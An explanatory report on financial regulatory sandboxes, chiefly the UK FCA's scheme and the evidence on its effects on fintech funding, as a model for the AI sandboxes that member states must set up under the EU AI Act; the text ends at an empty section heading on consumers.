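# Financial regulatory sandboxes as a model for supervised testing of AI under the EU AI Act

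## What is a regulatory sandbox, and why did the EU adopt the idea for AI?

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a regulator supervises the time-limited testing of a new product under agreed conditions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial services, opened the first scheme of that name in 2016, and within four years more than fifty countries had set up or announced financial sandboxes. The European Union applied the idea to artificial intelligence in its AI Act, the general law on AI that it adopted in 2024. The Act now requires every member state to have an AI sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027.

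The term "sandbox" comes from software. Developers run suspicious code in an isolated environment so that it cannot damage the host machine or the network, as the World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) explains. The metaphor is slightly misleading because tests in a regulatory sandbox usually involve real customers. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the plan for the British scheme, describes a "safe space" where businesses can test new products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences.

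The plan's first example is robo-advice, which is investment advice produced by an algorithm. A firm would open its advice platform to a limited number of consumers, and human financial advisers would review the algorithm's advice before any transaction went through. The firm would learn how people use the platform and how the algorithm compares with a human adviser, without any consumer losing savings to a bad recommendation.

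### Advice, facilities and supervised tests

People use the word loosely, so it helps to separate the sandbox from two neighbours.

An innovation hub is a contact point where a company can get advice on which rules apply to its idea, generally without any testing. The FCA had a hub before it had a sandbox. In the hub's first year, the FCA helped more than 175 businesses, and five new businesses obtained a licence. Hubs require less of a regulator than sandboxes do, and they are more common. In January 2019, 21 member states had hubs and only five had sandboxes in operation, according to ESMA's *ESAs publish joint report on regulatory sandboxes and innovation hubs* (2019), an announcement from the EU's financial supervisors.

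A testbed offers facilities, such as a laboratory, a stretch of road or a set of data, mostly for testing whether a technology works. In Baden-Württemberg, for instance, a consortium of scientific and municipal partners runs a testbed where companies try out automated driving in real conditions. The European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023), a staff guide to the different kinds of experiment, notes that testbeds usually have no link with regulation and do not need a public authority's involvement. The European Union's rules for sandboxes on digital public services likewise reserve sandboxes for open regulatory questions and allow purely technical experiments to go to a testbed.

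Some regulatory sandboxes suspend rules, but the European Commission treats exemptions as optional and the involvement of a competent authority as essential. The term therefore covers both schemes that temporarily lift legal requirements and schemes in which officials only explain how to meet them. The French data protection authority runs a sandbox of the second kind, which lifts no legal requirements. This distinction matters when someone argues that sandboxes will work in one field because they worked in another, since the two fields may use different kinds.

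### Licensing a firm and checking a product

What a sandbox can offer depends on how the law around it works, and here finance and AI differ.

Financial regulation largely works by licensing firms. A company needs authorisation, the licence to carry on regulated financial business, before it serves its first customer. In FCA slides on the planned sandbox, Ferguson (2016) identified the barrier for newcomers: providing financial services without authorisation is a criminal offence. A start-up therefore has to pay for a licence application before it can find out whether anyone wants its product. The FCA's main solution was restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only what the test requires.

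Product regulation, unlike financial regulation, sets requirements for the product instead of licensing the company. A toy manufacturer, for example, needs no licence. It checks that its toys meet the legal requirements, declares that they do and puts them on sale. Public authorities inspect toys in the shops and can order dangerous ones off the market. The AI Act works in a similar way. Most companies that bring an AI system to market in the EU don't need a regulator's permission to operate or to launch the system, so an authority that runs an AI sandbox usually has no limited licence to offer.

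### The working vocabulary of the AI Act

The Act classifies AI systems by how risky their uses are. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The great majority of systems are at the bottom and face few or no requirements. The sandbox debate is mainly about high-risk systems, the level just below the bans, because the Act's heaviest requirements apply to them.

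An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can serve a use that the Act lists, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets credit, or certain kinds of police work. It can also be a safety component of a product that already falls under EU safety law and needs outside assessment, as with some AI in robot-assisted surgery. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, narrowed the second category. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

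The software company that develops the CV sorter and sells it under its own name is the *provider*. The employer that uses it to sift applications is the *deployer*. The applicant whose CV is ranked at the bottom is an *affected person*, someone the system's output has consequences for, whether or not they chose to deal with it. The Act places most of its requirements on the provider, who has to manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible.

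Before the sorter goes on sale, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system meets these requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself. In some other cases, an outside organisation designated by a national authority, called a *notified body*, does it. Following an official technical standard can make the check easier because it gives the provider a *presumption of conformity*, meaning the system counts as compliant on the points the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

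Once the system is on the market, the *market surveillance authority* takes over. It can investigate the system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it. It is one of the national *competent authorities*, the Act's general name for the public bodies that enforce it or run its sandboxes.

The EU AI Act's *Measures in Support of Innovation*, the chapter with the sandbox articles, defines a regulatory sandbox as a controlled framework in which providers and prospective providers can develop, train, validate and test an innovative AI system. The work is supervised, limited in time, and follows a sandbox plan agreed with the authority. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

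The AI sandbox is broader than the financial version. The World Bank observes that firms applying to a financial sandbox have typically already built their product and want to try it on the market. A provider could enter an AI sandbox with a model it has yet to train, and could leave without having tried it on the public. Some AI sandboxes may therefore closely resemble hubs or testbeds.

### From London to Brussels

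The World Bank dates sandboxes in financial regulation to 2012, when the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau launched Project Catalyst to encourage consumer-friendly innovation. The FCA's scheme later made the term popular. The UK's Government Office for Science recommended the idea, the Treasury asked the FCA whether it was feasible, and the FCA replied in November 2015 that it was, within the limits EU law then set. Applications opened in June 2016. The FCA received 146 applications in the first two rounds and supported 50 firms, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*.

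In 2015, the FCA argued for the scheme on the grounds that firms unsure how the regulator will react launch later, raise less money, or drop ideas before testing them. It cited estimates that this uncertainty could lengthen the time to market by about a third, at a cost of about 8% of a product's lifetime revenue, and could cut a company's valuation by about 15%. The first two estimates came from a study of medical technology and the third from a report on biopharmaceuticals, so the case for a financial sandbox itself relied on evidence from an industry with quite different rules.

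Sandboxes spread quickly. By 2020 the World Bank had counted 73 for fintech (financial technology) in 57 countries. Regulators had created more than half of them in 2018 and 2019, and about 70% were in emerging and developing economies. These figures are better evidence that regulators liked the idea than that it worked, since some authorities set up a sandbox partly to keep pace with their neighbours or to signal that they were open to innovation. Singapore's authorities, among the first to adopt the sandbox, called it a tool of last resort, for cases where a firm does not understand the rules or cannot meet them from the outset.

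In the EU, the idea moved from finance into general policy. The European Parliament called for sandboxes in several resolutions from 2019 onwards. In November 2020 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted conclusions in favour of sandboxes on the grounds that they help small companies grow and help regulators find the best rules from real-world evidence. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, contained a common framework for AI sandboxes that member states could choose to use. The final Act, which became law in 2024, made sandboxes compulsory for member states.

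*AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note by Marcelin from April 2026, lists the EU's reasons as legal certainty, faster access to the single market, evidence-based learning by regulators, the sharing of good practice, and support for innovation and competitiveness. The first two resemble the reasons the FCA gave in 2015.

Learning by regulators matters more for AI than it did for finance. The FCA had an established rulebook and needed to understand new products, whereas the authorities under the AI Act must also work with a new rulebook that hardly anyone has experience of applying. While the Act was still under negotiation, the European Commission argued that when regulation of a complex technology is only just emerging, practical experience from experiments can inform the guidance and standards that everyone else relies on to understand what the law requires. On that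 view, a sandbox is useful even to companies that never enter it, provided the authorities publish what they learn.

### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages. The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, changed the dates relevant to this report.

| | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Each member state has an AI sandbox in operation | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
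| High-risk duties, listed uses (hiring, credit, policing and so on) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union said it delayed the high-risk duties because the technical standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were behind schedule. The Commission had wanted the duties to start only once it had confirmed that the standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the changes by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council had asked for still more time for the sandboxes, until 2 December 2027.

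Under the original timetable, the sandboxes and the duties for listed uses would have started on the same day, leaving providers no time to prepare in a sandbox. Now, if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the provider of a CV-sorting tool has only four months to use it before the duties apply. Providers of AI in regulated products have a year.

Providers can also avoid the deadline by launching early. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider that lawfully places a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design stays unchanged. If the design changes significantly, the full requirements apply, including conformity assessment. A company with a nearly finished product in autumn 2027 may well prefer an early launch to a supervised test.

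### The question for high-risk AI

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Act as a new and unique setting for sandboxes because of the range of risks it covers. By contrast, the customers in the FCA's robo-advice example have chosen to use the platform, and a human adviser can catch poor advice before any money moves. The firm also needs a licence, which the regulator can limit to the scope of the test.

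Much of this is different for software that sorts CVs. The applicant wants a job and may not want anything to do with the software. The provider needs no licence, and it may retrain the model after the test, so a year later an employer may be using a slightly different system from the one the authority saw. A recruiter could still check each decision, as the financial adviser does, but would have to read the CVs that the software was bought to sift. These differences raise the question of which features made the financial sandbox work and whether they are present for high-risk AI.

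## How does the UK financial sandbox work?

Firms in the FCA's sandbox must still comply with financial law. Even a firm that plans to serve only fifty people for three months needs authorisation if its business is regulated. The sandbox changes how much the firm has to prove to get that authorisation, and how closely the regulator works with it during the test.

### A smaller licence instead of an exemption

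In 2015 the FCA considered the simplest answer to the licensing problem, which was to let start-ups test without a licence. The government could have either added sandbox firms to the list of exempt businesses or declared that a sandbox test does not count as business. Both ideas failed because EU law, which bound the UK at the time, required banks, mortgage lenders, investment firms, some insurers and several other kinds of company to hold an authorisation or registration, and no British exemption could release them from it. An exemption would also have left test customers without the official compensation scheme, and the FCA worried that some firms would use it as cover for ordinary unlicensed business.

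So the FCA still requires a licence but offers a limited one for testing, called restricted authorisation. A firm normally has to show that it has the skills and money to run its intended business. Under restricted authorisation, it only has to meet requirements proportionate to the test. If the test goes well and the firm can meet the full requirements, it asks the FCA to lift the restrictions instead of applying for a new licence. The FCA already had a similar process for new banks.

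Firms that already held a licence could legally launch a new product, but they feared that the FCA would later decide it broke the rules. Technology companies that supplied these firms had the same concern. A restricted licence helps neither group, so the FCA needed other tools.

It also suggested an arrangement that the industry could run itself. A non-profit "umbrella" company would obtain authorisation and let start-ups test under its licence, as its representatives. Start-ups would get to market faster this way than with their own restricted licence, but the FCA would see less of the tests. The law did not allow the arrangement for underwriting insurance or managing investments.

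### Getting in

An applicant has to meet five criteria, which have changed little since 2015. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* give signs for and against each one:

- In scope: the product is meant for the UK market, and it is either a regulated activity or something that regulated firms may use.
- Genuine innovation: a search turns up few comparable products. A superficial variation on an existing model counts against the applicant.
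- Consumer benefit: customers are likely to get a better deal, such as a lower price or better security, and the firm has thought about the risks to them.
- Need for support: the product does not fit easily into the existing rules, or full authorisation would cost too much for a short test.
- Readiness: the firm has a developed testing plan, the resources to carry it out and the means to compensate customers.

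The fourth criterion keeps out firms that could get their answer elsewhere. A bank with its own FCA supervisor, for example, can ask that supervisor. In its application guide, the FCA also counts it against a firm if its real aim is to get an endorsement or a quality mark.

The readiness requirement was more modest in 2015, when the FCA called it "background research". Applicants now have to be early enough to need the regulator's help and mature enough to test with real customers. Under the guide, the FCA also considers whether they can pay for both the authorisation process and the whole test. The sandbox therefore makes a licence cheaper to obtain, though it is still not cheap. Most firms in a survey of participants by the consultancy Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance found the authorisation process daunting, and start-ups with no experience of financial regulation struggled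 most, according to Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox*.

The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* describes the current two-stage procedure. The sandbox team first screens applications, usually within two to three weeks, and closes those that fail the criteria, without detailed feedback or any right of appeal. A panel of senior FCA officials then considers the rest, with a target of 8 to 12 weeks. An accepted firm gets around four weeks to prepare its test. If it needs a restricted authorisation, it has to apply separately to the FCA's licensing staff, so a firm can wait 15 weeks for a place before applying for the licence it needs to start.

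### The testing plan and its limits

The plan has to state what the firm wants to find out, what result it expects and what it will compare that result with. In one early test, a large firm and a fintech company offered customers a tool that identified money they could afford to save. The FCA reported that users saved at a significantly higher rate than a control group of similar customers. Many other firms simply wanted to find out whether anyone would buy their product.

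Most of the people the FCA consulted thought three to six months was a suitable length for a test, and firms now normally test for around six months. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* state that the number of customers will be strictly limited but give no standard figure. A firm needs enough customers to produce statistically relevant data, but adding customers exposes more people to the risk. Firms have to find these customers themselves, which is harder for a start-up than for a bank.

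McKee and Troullinou (2022) explain in *Innovation* that a test plan can limit the type of customer, the number of customers or the volume of transactions. If a firm has a restricted authorisation, the FCA writes these limits into its licence, so the firm would be acting outside its permission if it took on extra customers. The FCA also keeps tests small so that they don't endanger the financial system.

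Every plan must also explain how the firm would stop the test early, including what would happen to people who had already bought the product, how the firm would contact them and how it would handle their claims.

### The tools

The FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool in the first two rounds, when nearly all the start-ups it accepted needed it. However, companies that wanted to underwrite insurance or run a trading platform often could not meet even the initial requirements, which for trading platforms include substantial capital and stress-tested systems. Payment and electronic money firms come under separate regulations instead, which offer small companies a lighter registration.

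Individual guidance suits a firm that does not know how a rule applies to its product. The FCA explains how it interprets the rule for that test, and a firm that follows the guidance can be certain the FCA will not take action against it. The FCA also offers an "informal steer", an early view of the possible regulatory implications of an unfinished product. A firm relies on a steer at its own risk, because the FCA may change its view and its senior management may not have seen the steer.

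Waivers are for tests that would clearly break an FCA rule. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 allows the FCA to waive or modify a rule for a firm if complying would either be unduly burdensome or fail to achieve the rule's purpose, and if the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives.

The FCA can issue a no-enforcement-action letter when it cannot offer guidance or a waiver but thinks the circumstances justify some reassurance. It planned to do so only where it was reasonably satisfied that the test did not breach its requirements. Unlike a waiver, which covers a known breach, the letter covers uncertainty about whether the test complies. It protects the firm from FCA disciplinary action over the test, but only until the test ends. The FCA can still close the test, and the firm remains liable to its customers.

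The FCA can use these tools only within its own powers. The duty to hold an authorisation comes from an Act of Parliament, so the FCA cannot waive it. In 2015 it also could not waive requirements derived from EU law, such as capital requirements, and it pointed out that this would remain true even if Parliament relaxed the conditions for waivers. The UK has since left the EU, and the FCA now describes the limit as "national or international law".

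### Who bears the loss if a test goes wrong

Test customers can lose real money. The FCA weighed four ways of protecting them in its 2015 report.

One option was to copy clinical trials and test only on people who had given informed consent after hearing about the risks and the available compensation. The FCA thought this would work only for sophisticated customers, since others might not understand that they had limited their rights. It could also distort the results, because people who know they are in a test may behave differently and cautious people may refuse to join.

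At the other extreme, the firm would have to compensate customers for every loss, including investment losses, and prove in advance that it had the capital to do so. This would give test customers more protection than customers of ordinary financial firms have. But only large companies could afford it, and customers who know they cannot lose money may not behave as they normally would.

Test customers could instead have the same rights as other customers. They would complain to the firm, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. If the firm collapsed, they could claim compensation from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. This system already existed, but start-ups would have to pay fees to both bodies.

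The FCA preferred to decide case by case. Each firm would propose its own combination of disclosure, protection and compensation, and the FCA would accept it or ask for more. The FCA favoured this approach partly because it had a legal duty to promote competition, which a sandbox open only to rich firms would not serve. It acknowledged that customers could suffer if it misjudged the protection a test needed.

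The FCA later added minimum protections to this approach. Under its default standards, retail consumers should not bear the risks of testing and must always have access to the ombudsman and the compensation scheme. Only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims, where the law allows it. The FCA was less strict about telling people that they were part of a test. It held that disclosure to retail customers might be necessary, depending on the risks, and in 2015 it had left open the possibility of testing on customers without their knowledge if the other safeguards were sufficient. These customers would still know that they were buying a financial product.

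The additional safeguards depended on what could go wrong. One firm in the early rounds promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of its market value interest-free. The FCA made the firm hold more capital than normally required, to cover the homes it might fail to sell. The description fits Nested, a member of the first cohort according to Property Industry Eye's *Proptech firm Nested wins place in FCA's pioneering programme*.

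Other risks needed different measures. Firms that used a digital currency to send money abroad often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. One firm with a fully automated advice service sent customers their report at once but told them not to act on it until a qualified adviser had checked the advice and a second message had confirmed that it was suitable.

### Supervision and exit

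Each firm has a case officer, who helps design the test and brings in specialists from elsewhere in the FCA. When a firm sets up its test, the FCA also reviews the firm's technology and its resilience to cyberattacks. How often the firm then reports depends on its test plan. For a blockchain transaction tool, the FCA suggested checking daily whether transactions went through correctly and on time.

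The case officer answers the firm's questions about the FCA's rules and expectations, but the firm must work out how to comply and demonstrate that it does. The FCA says that its help is "not comparable to the services of a compliance consultant".

Within three months of the end of the test, the firm sends the FCA a report on the results. The FCA reviews the report, but the firm decides whether to launch the product more widely. A firm with a restricted authorisation first has to apply to the FCA to remove the restrictions.

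One firm in the first two rounds ended its test early, using its exit plan because too few customers wanted the product. The survey by Deloitte and Innovate Finance found that exit was the least clear stage and that some firms had no definite "graduation day", FF News reported.

### One test from start to finish

Laka, a start-up that insures expensive bicycles, wanted to charge its customers at the end of each month instead of in advance. It would add up the claims settled during the month and divide the cost among its members, who would pay nothing in a month without claims.

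Laka's plan to pay claims first and collect the money later somewhat resembled lending, which raised a legal question before any customer had signed up. Co-founder Tobias Taupitz told NS Insurance that the original plan made the company look more like a consumer finance business than an insurer, and that the founders had to change it slightly. According to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* review, the firm asked whether it was a managing general agent, which arranges and administers policies on an insurer's behalf, or came under consumer finance. The FCA gave it an informal steer on which regulated activities were involved, and Laka then applied for a restricted authorisation.

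The large insurer Zurich underwrote the policies, so Laka did not carry the insurance risk itself. The FCA had suggested this arrangement for start-ups unable to qualify as insurers. Laka also capped the monthly charge. The cap was around the market rate, according to BikeBiz's *Fintech start-up creates disruptive peer-enabled cycle insurance*, so even a month with many claims would cost a customer about as much as ordinary insurance.

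Laka reported that its customers made no claims from January to March and so paid nothing. In April they paid a small premium for the first time. The average customer had a bicycle worth £2,187 and saved about £47 compared with the market price.

These are the company's own figures, and a quarter without claims is a weak test of a model whose new feature is how it shares out claims. However, the sandbox settled the legal question and gave Laka a licence to start with. The company later obtained authorisation without restrictions and now sells its insurance on a larger scale.

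### From fixed rounds to an open door

At first the FCA admitted firms in groups called cohorts, with two six-month testing periods a year. Since August 2021 firms have been able to apply at any time, according to McKee and Troullinou. The table shows how admissions changed, using figures the FCA (2026) released in response to a freedom of information request. It leaves out January to March 2024, for which the FCA gave no separate figure.

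| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016 to 2021 | 501 | 166 | 33% |
| After the seventh cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

The rates for single periods are rough, because some applications were still awaiting a decision and the FCA derived some of the numbers from published totals. Even so, the scheme has plainly been harder to enter with an open application window than it was in the cohort years.

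The FCA's *Innovation Insights*, published in 2026, reports that the regulator received 194 applications in total for the sandbox and its advice service, Innovation Pathways, in the calendar year 2025, up from 130 in 2024. About 95 of them (49%) were for the sandbox, roughly twice as many as the year before. The FCA accepted 13% of the sandbox applications and 31% of those for Innovation Pathways. Across the two services, 87% of applicants were start-ups with fewer than ten employees.

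The reasons for rejection follow from the criteria. The FCA often turned down payment services, "buy now, pay later" schemes and peer-to-peer lending because these had become conventional. It also rejected many personal finance tools that resembled established products. The FCA supports tokenisation (representing assets such as property as tradable digital units), but it often rejected tokenisation firms because they had no suitable testing plan or could not explain how consumers would benefit within a limited test. Some rejected firms could go straight to the normal licensing process, so rejection from the sandbox did not necessarily keep a product off the market.

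The FCA is also bringing back cohorts, now organised around subjects it chooses, while keeping the general scheme open. It has run one for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, while it prepares new rules for cryptoassets. Another, on tools for modelling climate scenarios, took applications in October and November 2026, and the FCA expects testing to begin in early 2027. In the original model, each firm brought its own question, which made the results hard to compare. By having several firms test similar products at once, the FCA hopes to gather comparable evidence on how its policy proposals work in practice.

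The UK government wants to extend the idea of a limited licence. *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* proposes letting the FCA give firms time-limited permission to carry on some regulated business while they work towards full authorisation. The proposal came from the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, who noted that some innovative start-ups find it hard to meet all the conditions for a licence immediately. The FCA had identified the same obstacle in 2015.

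## What did financial sandboxes achieve?

Start-ups that went through the FCA's sandbox attracted investment more often than similar companies outside it. It is less clear how much of this difference the sandbox caused, because the FCA chooses which firms to admit, and sensible criteria will tend to favour firms that would have done well anyway. There is much less evidence on whether sandboxes protected consumers or improved the rules.

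### The FCA's own figures

The FCA accepted 24 firms into its first cohort. In October 2017 it reported that 75% of them had completed their tests and that about 90% of those, or roughly two-thirds of the cohort, were continuing towards a wider launch. At least 40% of the firms that completed their tests had received investment during or after testing. Around a third of the firms that tested had changed their business model significantly before launch, which is probably the best evidence in the report that firms learned from the tests.

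The 2017 review based its claim that the sandbox shortened the route to market on feedback from firms. The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), an evaluation of all its innovation services, reported that the regulator decided licence applications from the sandbox's insurance intermediaries and payments firms in around 60% of the usual time. The FCA warned that the samples were small and that the figure left out the weeks of help these firms got before they applied.

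The FCA's speech *Deeds not words*, given on the day of publication, described this as firms coming "to market 40% faster", a saving of three months. But a licence application is only one stage on the way to market. The wait for a sandbox place can now be 15 weeks, which would use up the whole saving.

Much of the gain in speed seems to come from early attention from officials rather than from the live test. The FCA also ran a support service for new asset managers, separate from the sandbox, where the time to decide an application fell from 199 days to 102.

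The evaluation also compared survival rates. After about two years, 76% of the first cohort were still active in the UK, against 57% of the applicants the FCA had turned down. Rejected applicants are a reasonable comparison group in that they also wanted a place, but the FCA had rejected firms partly for lacking a developed plan or the money to carry it out, and such firms are more likely to fail with or without a sandbox. Only 15 of the first cohort's participants were start-ups. The others included established companies such as HSBC, which was very unlikely to close within two years. The FCA acknowledged that it could not know how each firm would have fared without its support.

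### Comparing firms before and after entry

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) estimates that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox and that their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. Entry also had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), an earlier version of the study, describes the funding analysis in detail. The FCA had accepted 118 firms in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019. Cornelli and colleagues used PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, to calculate how much each firm had raised in every quarter from the start of 2014 to the middle of 2019. They excluded firms with incomplete records and large companies such as Lloyds, which left 56 firms.

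They then compared firms already in the sandbox with those that would enter later. They also compared sandbox firms with fintechs that never entered. For 54 of the 56 sandbox firms, they found a total of 158 such fintechs of similar age, industry, location and business status, with a chief executive of the same gender.

To see how the calculation works, suppose firm A raises £100,000 in the year before it enters the sandbox and £130,000 in the year after. Over the same two years, firm B, which stays outside the sandbox, raises £80,000 and then £95,000. A's funding grows by £30,000, but B's grows by £15,000 without the sandbox, perhaps because investors have become keener on fintech in general. Economists subtract B's growth from A's and attribute the remaining £15,000 to the sandbox, a method they call difference-in-differences.

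Comparing the two firms only in the second year would show a gap of £35,000. But £20,000 of that gap existed before A entered. This part is a *selection effect*, which reflects what kind of firm gets in. The other £15,000 is the estimated *treatment effect*, the difference that entry made.

The calculation assumes that A and B would have grown by the same amount if neither had entered a sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues checked this as far as they could. Before entry, firms in the earlier cohorts were not growing more than those in the later ones, and the cohorts looked similar in age, location and leadership, with a few exceptions.

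Both comparisons showed an increase in capital of about 15%. The 50% increase in the chance of raising money was from a low base. In an average quarter, 6.1% of firms raised any money, and entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points, or about three more firms in every hundred. The FCA cites both percentages in its ten-year review as the findings of an independent study.

Cornelli and colleagues translate the 15% increase into $700,000 by applying it to the average deal of $4.7 million, but a few very large deals pull that average up, so a typical firm would have gained much less. The percentage itself is also hard to estimate, because firms raised nothing in more than 90% of quarters and a percentage increase from zero has no meaning. The researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms, a common remedy whose results depend partly on the units of the data. They got similar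 results from models designed for data with many zeros, but I would still trust the direction of the effect more than its exact size.

### What investors responded to

Cornelli and colleagues offer two explanations for the increase. Investors may learn something about a firm from its place in the sandbox, or the sandbox may reduce the cost and uncertainty of dealing with regulation.

The effect was largest where investors know least, as we would expect if they are learning something. Firms under five years old gained, while older ones gained little. The effect on venture capital deals, where investors usually have little track record to go on, was about twice the effect on other deals. The number of first-time investors rose by at least 30%, and more of the new money came from the United States. The increase for foreign investors as a whole was large but statistically uncertain.

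The evidence for lower regulatory costs is more indirect. Firms gained less from entering the sandbox if their chief executive had a background in law or finance, presumably because these firms had less need for a case officer to explain the rules.

A third possibility is that the sandbox simply gives firms publicity. Cornelli and colleagues reject this explanation, arguing that publicity should help all firms equally. In a footnote, however, they concede that it could help small, young firms more by bringing them to investors' notice. Their results therefore can't fully distinguish whether the sandbox improves investors' opinion of a firm or just makes them aware of it.

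The timing suggests that admission itself mattered a good deal. Funding rose in the first quarter after entry, peaked in the third and returned to normal after about two years. Excluding the first year after entry left no significant effect. Since a test normally takes around six months, investors began to respond before most firms could show them any results.

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) quotes interviews by the consultancy Deloitte, which also suggest that acceptance made firms more credible to investors and customers. Yet the FCA says it does not focus on whether an applicant's business is commercially viable or would make a profitable investment. Investors may be reading too much into admission, or they may value what the FCA does check, such as whether the product is new and whether the firm is ready to test it.

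Admission to the sandbox is a useful signal to investors only because the FCA rejects some applicants. Some of the benefit to participants may also come at the expense of firms outside the sandbox, and critics have questioned whether this is fair.

### A study that found selection instead

Hellmann and colleagues studied the same five cohorts and came to a different conclusion. They used a database of high-growth companies to pair each sandbox firm with a start-up founded in the same year and industry. They then tested separately whether sandbox firms did better than their counterparts and whether they did better after entry than before.

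Sandbox firms had about 22 employees on average, compared with about 11 at the other firms in the database. They also raised capital more often, in 17.4% of quarters compared with 12.8%, though the amounts were not significantly larger. The comparison was demanding because one way a company gets into the database is by receiving an equity investment.

Hellmann and colleagues found no evidence that entering the sandbox helped firms raise money. Firms raised money in 19.6% of quarters before entering and 16.2% afterwards, but the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero after controlling for industry and general market conditions. They concluded that the sandbox does more to screen firms than to give them momentum.

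| | Cornelli and colleagues | Hellmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox firms in the funding analysis | 56 (54 with counterparts) | 38 |
| Comparison firms outside the sandbox | 158 | 38 |
| Average chance of raising money in a quarter | 6.1% | 15.1% |
| Change in that chance after entry | +3.1 points | −1.4 points, not significant |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 pairs, too few to measure the change precisely. Their published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to +6 percentage points, and an increase of 3.1 points is well within that range. Any effect of entry was too small for their sample to detect, but that does not show there was none.

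The 50% figure is harder to reconcile with their data. A 50% increase on an average of 15.1% would be about 7.5 points, which is outside that interval. The difference in averages also shows how much the results depend on which firms and quarters the researchers included.

Hellmann and colleagues also compared earlier and later entrants using only sandbox firms, much as Cornelli and colleagues had done. The estimated change in the chance of raising money was now slightly positive, at 1.4 percentage points, but still very uncertain. Weak evidence also suggested that firms employed more people after entry.

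Part of the disagreement may come from the statistical models. Hellmann and colleagues point out that they only controlled for firm characteristics, such as age and location, while Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of sandbox entry vary with those characteristics. When a model lets the effect vary, its main estimate can describe one particular type of firm instead of the average firm.

Cornelli and colleagues compare sandbox firms with each other, which avoids the problem that accepted firms are better than rejected ones, but they cannot rule out that firms enter at a favourable moment. According to *Theme 4*, a page of FCA performance data, the regulator gives priority to firms that are ready for live testing and can apply for authorisation within three months. A start-up at that stage is probably about to seek funding for its launch, so its funding could jump just after entry even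 if the sandbox had no effect. Checking for earlier funding trends would not reveal this.

Hellmann and colleagues mainly find a selection effect, but they can't tell whether the FCA is good at spotting strong firms or strong firms are more likely to apply. Comparing firms that narrowly got in with firms that narrowly missed out would help with both problems, but neither study does this.

Taken together, the studies make a modest boost to young firms' funding likely. Simply comparing firms inside and outside the sandbox will overstate it.

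### Effects on other start-ups

Hellmann and colleagues found signs that the industry as a whole gained, rather than investors merely moving their money from other start-ups to sandbox firms. For each firm that entered the sandbox, the number of new high-growth start-ups in the same industry was about 9% higher two quarters later. Four quarters later, about 4% more of the industry's other start-ups raised capital. This second result counts companies, so it does not show whether they raised more money in total.

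They attribute this to imitation. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the UK agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same solution, which made it cheaper for them to start.

This would be an important benefit because it reaches companies that never entered the sandbox, but the evidence is patchy. Hellmann and colleagues estimated effects on new companies and on fundraising for each of the four quarters after entry. Two of these eight estimates were clearly significant and a third was borderline. They found no significant link in the quarters before entry, which counts against the FCA just admitting firms from industries that were already booming, though it could still have picked industries that were about to boom.

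The speed of the response also slightly weakens the imitation explanation. Two quarters after entry, many tests would still have been running or only just finished, so newcomers had little time to copy a proven solution. They may instead have reacted to the FCA's apparent openness to their kind of business.

### Evidence from other countries

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from the UK. Goo and Heo (2020) compared countries and found that sandboxes helped fintechs attract venture capital (cited in Allen, 2025, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The sandbox's effect is hard to isolate in such a comparison because governments that open one often try to attract fintech companies in other ways too.

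Regulators gave a less favourable account in a 2019 report written with the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance for the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance. As Allen notes, the report concluded that sandboxes were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bringing more people into the financial system. Regulators could settle most questions raised in sandbox tests without live testing, often more cheaply through an innovation office. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated the resources a sandbox would take.

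Cross-border tests produced very little. In October 2020, an international network of regulators opened its first round of applications from firms that wanted to test in several countries at once. It received 38 applications. Nine firms passed the assessment, and two reached live testing.

### Consumers and the quality of rules

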